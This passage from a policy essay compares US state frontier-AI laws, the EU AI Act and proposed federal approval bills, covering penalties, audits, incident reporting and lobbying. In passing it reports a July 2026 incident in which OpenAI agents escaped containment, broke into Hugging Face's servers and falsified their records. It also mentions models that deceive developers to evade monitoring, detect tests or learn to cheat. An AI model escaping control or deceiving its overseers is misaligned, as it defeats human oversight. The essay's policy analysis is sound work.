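| Whistleblowers | Protects safety staff | No special protection | Protects staff who raise safety concerns | General EU whistleblower law | Inform |
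| Must control risks | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework | Follow its own framework, with a yearly audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Meet conditions, self-written in the US |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office | |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Pay |
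| Can halt a model | No | No | No | Can restrict or withdraw it in the EU | Stop, in one market |

### Rules that developers write for themselves

The three American laws share most of their wording. Each requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they decide that a capability is dangerous, how they secure unreleased weights and how they use outside evaluators. None sets minimum standards for these topics. The California State Assembly, analysing an earlier draft of Senate Bill 53, described the draft as a light-touch approach that prescribed no particular standards.

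A developer could comply by promising either to withhold any model that helps an amateur make a pathogen or merely to "consider appropriate mitigations". Only the first promise would give the attorney general something definite to enforce, so lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises, as they do with statements to investors.

Earlier bills were stricter. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid disasters. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar duty. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) describes it as a requirement for "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks. Penalties ran from $10 million to $30 million. The governor signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according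 to the law firm Davis Polk. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), omits that duty and sets penalties a tenth as large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed the same shift from liability to transparency in state bills after the 2024 veto.

The remaining requirements were close to what the industry already did. The California Legislature wrote in its act that the major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks an industry practice. But under the act, a developer facing commercial pressure can no longer quietly ignore its framework.

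New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and keep it current. The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* words this like a licence requirement, providing that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current statement. The statement mainly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law sets a safety test for accepting it. In New York, a developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. A private company there must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a listed company need only list owners of 50% or more. If New York measures ownership by equity, Musk might not appear on SpaceX's list, even though he holds about 82% of the votes.

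New York's new office could matter more than the statement. It is part of the state's financial regulator, and developers pay for it through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The office can write rules, including ones that require more reporting after an incident. The act doesn't mention any power to limit what a model may do.

### An outside audit in Illinois

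From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

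The audit requirement improves on Boeing's arrangement, in which the company's own employees did certification work for the government. But the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework and published what it had to, and doesn't have to judge whether the model is safe. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass easily, while one that skipped specific tests it had promised would have to explain the gap in a public document.

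The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois act to federal securities law because the act requires disclosure and doesn't let the state decide which models are good or bad. The comparison fits all three state laws. One useful difference is that these laws require a developer to disclose danger to the public even if investors wouldn't care about it.

### Near misses that nobody has to report

The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the thresholds for casualties and property damage are high. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so an accident could reduce a developer's market value by $100 billion without meeting the definition.

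Only one category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to elicit it does not count.

It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to California. Nobody was hurt. Some of the agents falsified their records, which looks like deception, during a test of hacking ability that OpenAI presumably had not designed to provoke deception. So the incident might have been reportable, but only if it also showed a greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that.

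The act probably would not have required OpenAI to report most of the other losses of control that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges. Even if it had required OpenAI to report all of the roughly 53 it allegedly kept from the public, the maximum penalty would have been about $53 million. To capture near misses, a reporting rule would have to cover escapes that hurt nobody.

Under the state laws, a developer's framework and the regular risk summaries it sends the state also cover models it uses only internally. The developer does not have to publish a report on a new model until outsiders can use it. New York's office may share the confidential summaries with other authorities. But none of the three acts would let an official order a developer to switch off a model after reading in a summary that it was likely to escape.

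### Staff who report a danger

California protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company about a specific and substantial danger. If the developer punishes one of them, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report.

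An engineer outside the safety team must rely on general employment law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The act also doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public, so it wouldn't cover posts like Jacob Coxon's. In New York, all staff depend on general employment law, since the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois will require confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation.

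California requires large developers to let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must share those reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This less noticed rule may be the state's most useful one for a listed company, because directors accused of ignoring warnings will find it much harder to say that none reached them.

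### Europe's stronger powers

Beyond disclosure, the EU's AI Act requires a provider whose model poses systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue. A voluntary code of practice adds details, such as a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act binds all five.

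The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. A company that refused would face a fine, so in the short run it could pay and not comply, but few listed companies would openly defy the regulator of such a large market.

The three state laws together pull American regulation towards something comparable to the AI Act in the paperwork they require. The two most important differences are that no state sets its own standard for reducing risk and no state can withdraw a model. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* overlooks both when it argues that the laws are pulling American regulation towards something comparable to the Act.

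### The research exemption

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. If this exclusion covers the July break-in, the Act, which is the only one of the four laws that can stop a model, does not apply while a developer is training the model or testing it internally.

The companies have a good textual argument. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation, which is testing in the ordinary sense. Under the Act's preamble, a provider's duties also should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and don't affect people's rights.

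The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents ended up on another company's servers. But that limit seems meant for planned trials, and this was not planned. A better reply is that the Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, and probably protect those models with some of the same staff and systems that failed to contain the agents. The Commission could therefore investigate their security without claiming that the Act covers every unreleased model. The Act would still not reach a developer that never released anything in Europe, and a malicious owner might choose to operate that way.

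OpenAI had reported the July break-in to the AI Office. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, which fits the narrower theory. Lawyers contest whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

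The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal proceedings this month, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the decision may slip into January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

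### The record in California

Little evidence of compliance is available in California, partly because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The first public report on incidents, due in January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders may not learn which developer had which incident.

The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the act by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Rules that companies write for themselves can fail in this way, because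 a company can benefit from its own ambiguous wording.

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under the act, and Bonta's suit against OpenAI seeks its main remedies under older laws.

### What a breach would cost

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of about $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. That is an adjusted operating profit of about $1.85 billion, or $20 million a day.

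| Penalty | Maximum | Time Anthropic needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 1.2 hours |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 3.6 hours |
| New York, no disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | 4 seconds for each day's fine |
| EU, 3% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate | $2.0 billion | 100 days |

The EU figure slightly overstates the maximum fine. The cap depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current size. For a fine imposed this month, the cap would be based on 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

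A quarter's profit is only a rough guide to what a delay would cost, because the company would keep selling its existing models. Suppose holding back a new model for three months cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue, about $1.7 billion. Under the deterrence condition, a $2.0 billion fine would prevent a breach only if the chance of paying it in full were above about 83%. A $3 million fine would not prevent it even if detection were certain. Investors might care more about losing the lead than about losing sales. A 1% fall from Anthropic's first-day valuation would cost shareholders $17.5 billion.

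Fines alone would hardly deter a large developer, but breaching the state laws has other consequences. Directors who knowingly approve a breach lose the protection of the business judgment rule. A developer that publicly claims to follow its framework, and doesn't, may also have misled its investors, and an injured person could cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Senate Bill 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, and California's unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the attorney general could probably seek an injunction over a breach of the bill.

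In Europe, losing the market could cost a company more than the fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, withdrawing all its models there would cost it $3.4 billion in revenue a quarter. Most of these consequences depend on someone discovering the breach, and several require proof that the company knew.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

All four laws identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should identify large developers instead. Their illustrative rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year.

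They first argue that computation is a weak measure. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Lawyers would also have to settle what counts as training. A developer might restart a failed run halfway, or use one model to generate data for another, and it is unclear how much of that computation counts toward the final model.

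AI research by AI makes this worse. If a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations discovers a method ten times as efficient, its developer could train an equally capable successor from scratch with 2 × 10^25. California would not count the successor as a frontier model, so the developer could release it without publishing a safety report. The successor would still exceed the EU's lower threshold. After another tenfold improvement, an equally capable model would fall below that threshold too, and the EU would cover it only if the Commission designated it individually.

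Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy on the staff might steal a training method, or many small models might together cause harm that none could cause alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank's own procedures fail. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulating drugs individually makes more sense. An entity-based law could require a developer to report regularly on new capabilities in anything it was training, storing or using, and nobody would have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one.

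The state laws' revenue threshold leaves out a private owner who spends billions on research but sells nothing. A spending test would also cover such an owner.

A developer might try to split its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few frontier developers. They are more concerned that small developers would also be dangerous if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer to this problem. A group that stole a finished model would also spend almost nothing.

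Entity-based regulation settles which companies a law covers, but not how much the law requires of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and don't choose a point on it. The state laws already partly follow their design, since they combine a computation threshold with a revenue test and regulate some of the company's procedures. A better test for coverage would bring more of the right companies under the rules without making the rules stricter.

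### Whether weak laws are better than none

Critics of the state laws mainly called them burdensome and badly drafted. Kevin Frazier raised four objections to the RAISE Act, which Salib, a law professor, answers in Lawfare: the fines could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, the attorney general lacked resources, key terms were vague, and there might be too few qualified auditors. Other critics wanted Congress to set one national rule. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* still describes New York's law as in tension with the federal government's wish to avoid a "fragmented patchwork".

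Salib replies that nearly all of these objections would apply to any law, since every statute has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He argues that rejecting an imperfect bill makes sense only if a better one is available, and in June 2025 he saw no sign of one from Congress. He also predicted that states would find it easier to copy a good law than to write incompatible ones.

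He was largely right about the copying. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two. The remaining differences are manageable. For instance, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three states' ordinary deadlines.

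The criticism that the laws require too little is harder to answer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which developers had already adopted voluntarily. Salib's argument still favours passing such laws, because they give officials information they would otherwise lack and let them enforce specific promises. But he was defending a version of the RAISE Act that required appropriate safeguards, and New York removed that requirement before the law took effect. So the enacted statutes support premise 4 for the duty to inform and, in Europe, for conditions on models that developers sell, but none of them clearly lets an authority stop a training run.

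## Proposals to let governments delay or block a model

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals to let the federal government block a dangerous model, which no state law does. None has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

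The idea is a few years old. According to CSIS, OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee such models.

### How approval regulation works

Under approval regulation, a developer may not train, use or release a model until an authority permits it. The developer has to show that the model is safe enough, so the authority can refuse permission without showing that the model is dangerous.

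The law must first specify when developers have to apply. Most proposals base this on the amount of computation used in training. A bill from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) instead covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This is a more direct measure of danger, but a developer might not know whether the law covers its model until it has tested it. Developers also update their models constantly, so the law must define which changes require a new application.

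The developer then submits evidence, such as test results, a description of its safeguards and a record of any escapes. An examiner checks the evidence and ideally repeats the important tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this check will be effective only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that government examiners could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

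The examiner also needs a standard for judging models. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This resembles the test for a new drug, but a drug's risks fall mostly on patients who may benefit from it. A model worth $500 billion to its users could pass despite a 1% chance of a $40 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $400 billion. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes fixed hazard levels, each with required safeguards, like those US authorities already use for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories.

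The effect of a review deadline depends mainly on what happens if the examiner misses it. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. A large merger can usually go ahead after 30 days unless the government asks for more information or sues. The same examiners would stop far fewer models under the merger rule than under the drug rule. A developer that loses can appeal to a court, and legislators have to decide how far judges should defer to the examiner.

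### The three federal proposals

All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require outside evaluations of advanced models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |
| Who tests models | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
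| Power to block | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Can block a release; emergency orders |
| Limits on growth in capability | None | None reported | Regulator can require them |
| Liability | Shields verifiers from most lawsuits (July text) | No new rule reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

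Of these proposals, the MONITOR Act most resembles drug approval. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A statute would still matter, because a later president could abandon an informal practice.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, July text) sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on verifiers' reports and emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce decides on 1 March that a training run presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can issue a provisional order that day, without warning if there is no time for one. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so by 15 April the Secretary must issue a final order or let the run resume. A final order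 lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for as long as the danger continues. The developer can then ask a federal court in Washington to overturn the final order, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

These orders can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so this bill would clearly let an official stop a training run. They also apply to frontier developers of any revenue, including a private owner who sells nothing. The maximum fine for disobeying is $10 million a day, about half of Anthropic's recent daily operating profit, but anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Directors and officers would take the threat of prison much more seriously than the fine. It might not deter a malicious owner, but the government could get an injunction without having to prove irreparable harm, as courts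 usually require.

The July text has two weaknesses. It lets the regulator raise the computation threshold but not lower it as training becomes more efficient. It also devotes only a single line, in the definitions, to creating the official who must write nearly all the rules, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, points out.

The bill's most controversial feature was its effect on state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. The July bill was narrower, though it would still have blocked new state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

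Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before a developer's own staff could use them and again before release, and models would have to meet government standards. When the sponsors released an outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

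The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is delay. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the Act in June 2027, the evaluators might not start work until December 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as next year. If he is right, the emergency powers would be the only part of the Act in force when they were most needed. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a separate House bill would create a similar power on its own, letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

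### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

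Critics objected mainly to who would decide whether to delay or block a model, not to the size of the harm, for which California's law and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same numbers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

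Evaluators would certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

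Hashim acknowledges that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and AI that does AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

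A reasonable argument for involving a judge is that an official who can block any model can also punish a company for political reasons. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reflects the company's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. But the FRONTIER Act also protects companies from such abuse, through written reasons, hearings and orders that expire, and it lets the government act before going to court. Anthropic's draft therefore gives developers more protection than they need.

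### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer finishes a model, and an evaluator estimates a 3% chance that within a year someone will use it to release a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. Nobody knows of anyone planning such an attack.

Under Anthropic's draft, the harm is easily large enough and the evaluator has foreseen it. The lawyers would dispute whether the harm is imminent. The government could argue that the risk exists as soon as the model is available, even if the attack comes months later. The developer could reply that "imminent" must mean more than a 3% chance of an attack by an unknown person. A judge who also had to consider the developer's lost sales would probably agree with the developer. The developer could release the model unless the government won.

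Under the MONITOR Act, the developer could not release the model until the regulator approved it. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer had, for example, added filters that reduced the chance to 0.1%, and it would not need to identify a terrorist first. But the approval requirement applies only to release, so the developer's staff could meanwhile use the model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act would require an evaluation before that internal use as well.

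The burden of proof matters even more when tests are unreliable. Suppose 10 of 200 tested models are dangerous. The tests flag 8 of those 10, but also 19 of the 190 safe ones. A flagged model then has only a 30% chance of being dangerous, so a judge who blocked models only when danger was more likely than not would release all 27 flagged models.

A regulator that held back all 27 models would delay 19 safe ones to catch 8 dangerous ones. If each three-month delay cost $1.7 billion, as in the earlier example of Anthropic, the total would be about $46 billion, or $5.7 billion for each dangerous model caught. At the government's figure of $13 million per death prevented, the delays are worthwhile if each dangerous model would otherwise have killed more than about 440 people and three months is long enough to fix it. A model that helped cause a pandemic could kill far more people than that.

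### Free speech and limits on regulators

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to require permission before someone speaks, a requirement courts call a prior restraint. Developers could argue that a model's answers are speech, or that its weights are, especially if they publish the weights for anyone to download. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but never decided it because the government relaxed the rules.

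Other decisions favour regulation. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, although about 170 million Americans used it. The judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

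An approval requirement can probably survive a court challenge if it concerns what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. It is more vulnerable if a regulator refuses approval because of what a model might tell people, since even instructions for making a pathogen may be protected as speech. The government would then have to show a compelling interest, which it plainly has in preventing mass murder, and show that no less restrictive measure, such as a filter, would work. It would also need clear criteria, since courts strike down licensing schemes that let officials refuse permission to speak for any reason.

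In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. The July FRONTIER text meets part of this procedural standard by setting short deadlines and requiring the Secretary to justify each order with evidence. It is weakest on court review, because a developer generally can't challenge a provisional order until a final order replaces it, though courts can hear constitutional claims sooner. Orders against training or internal use are probably easier to defend in court than orders against release, because they don't stop anyone from speaking to the public.

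Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance, and in 2024 it ended judges' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. An agency that tried to license frontier models under an older, general law would therefore probably lose in court. A statute that expressly gives the Secretary power to suspend a model's development would largely avoid this problem. The agency would still have to write detailed rules, which takes months of notice and public comment, and then defend them against lawsuits.

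### Registration and licensed private regulators

A registry of models would be much less intrusive, at the bottom of the scale of constraint. In 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national registry of large AI models, in which developers would report what they were building without waiting for permission. A registry would still matter because the government can't halt a training run it doesn't know about. Lawmakers could strengthen the registry by forbidding cloud companies to supply chips for unregistered runs, which would also make it harder for a malicious owner to train a model in secret on rented chips.

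Private regulators are a compromise between government approval and self-regulation. In 2019 Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI, proposed that governments license private regulators and set the results they must achieve, and that companies choose among them. The regulators would compete to find better methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those that failed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, used the same argument to endorse the FRONTIER Act in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. He said freezing perfect rules in place would not work, and favoured verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

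The July bill holds verifiers to account mainly through their licences. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But it is immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths and serious injuries caused by its own wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the job without some immunity, but it means that a verifier that approves an unsafe model to keep a large customer risks mainly its licence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them, even though this put the agencies' reputations at risk.

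Licensing is still much better than the self-certification in Anthropic's draft, because someone other than the customer decides whether the verifier is competent. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for another safeguard, a law requiring every company to have independent monitors inside it. A monitor who is there every day is more likely to notice a problem than one who mostly reads the developer's reports.

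### Limits on how fast capability grows

Approval applies to one model at a time, so it may not prevent a series of small advances from adding up to a dangerous one. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by letting CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing models. To enforce a bound on capability growth, CAISI needs a way to measure capability.

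On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to each of the N words that actually come next, then

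perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. An inspector can measure perplexity with little compute, using text the developer has never seen. Perplexity also falls fairly predictably as training grows, so a developer could estimate before a run whether the model would cross a limit.

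Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped establish that relationship in 2020. On 4 December he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. This can make the model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could also make a model look weaker by training it to predict the test text slightly worse.

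Kaplan's objections make a convincing case against using perplexity as the only measure. The push towards reinforcement learning is the most worrying, because rewarding success can teach a model to cheat. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare models with people. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, although people were far better at most other things.

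Limits on inputs such as computation are easier to check, but they have to allow for better methods. If a law let developers double their computation each year, and better methods made each unit three times as productive over the same year, effective computation would grow sixfold. Tests of practical tasks come closest to measuring what matters, but they are expensive and a model may detect that it is being tested.

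The SAFE AI Act also includes a different kind of limit, one that doesn't depend on measuring capability. CAISI could require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An examiner inside the company could check whether a person had approved each experiment and change to the training code. It would be harder to check whether that person understood what they approved, especially once AI systems produced more code than anyone could read.

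## Whether the companies can keep binding limits from passing

Bills that would let an authority stop a training run already exist, but premise 5 requires a legislature to pass one. Someone can accept that companies obey the law and still doubt that such a bill will pass. A law-abiding company can try to avoid restraint by lobbying to shape the law. Lobbying is legal, so penalties can't deter it, and a large listed company has more means to lobby than most.

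Lobbying can also be cheap compared with what it saves. In the earlier example, holding back a model for three months cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion. A campaign that made a law requiring that delay ten percentage points less likely would be worth up to $170 million to the company, even if the law delayed only one model.

### The veto of 2024

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents said it would drive developers out of the state and discourage them from publishing model weights. Elon Musk supported the bill, and after it was amended, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected that it applied only to the largest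 and most expensive models, so it could miss dangerous small ones and burden harmless uses of large ones.

That criticism was reasonable, and Ball and Ramakrishnan later made a similar one about computation thresholds, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying worked. But Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the duty of care altogether instead of extending it to small models.

The veto also illustrates an advantage that opponents of any bill have, since they can stop it by winning at a single stage. In Congress a bill normally needs a committee's approval, the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

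### What the industry spends

In 2025 Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying on all subjects, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. AI companies' executives and investors have put much more into elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

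The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

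Leading the Future follows a model that the cryptocurrency industry developed with its own super PAC, Fairshake, of raising a very large sum, attacking candidates who favour regulation and rewarding allies in both parties. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Even a few attacks can deter other legislators if they remember them. Fairshake spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and claimed credit when he lost his seat.

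### The contest over Alex Bores

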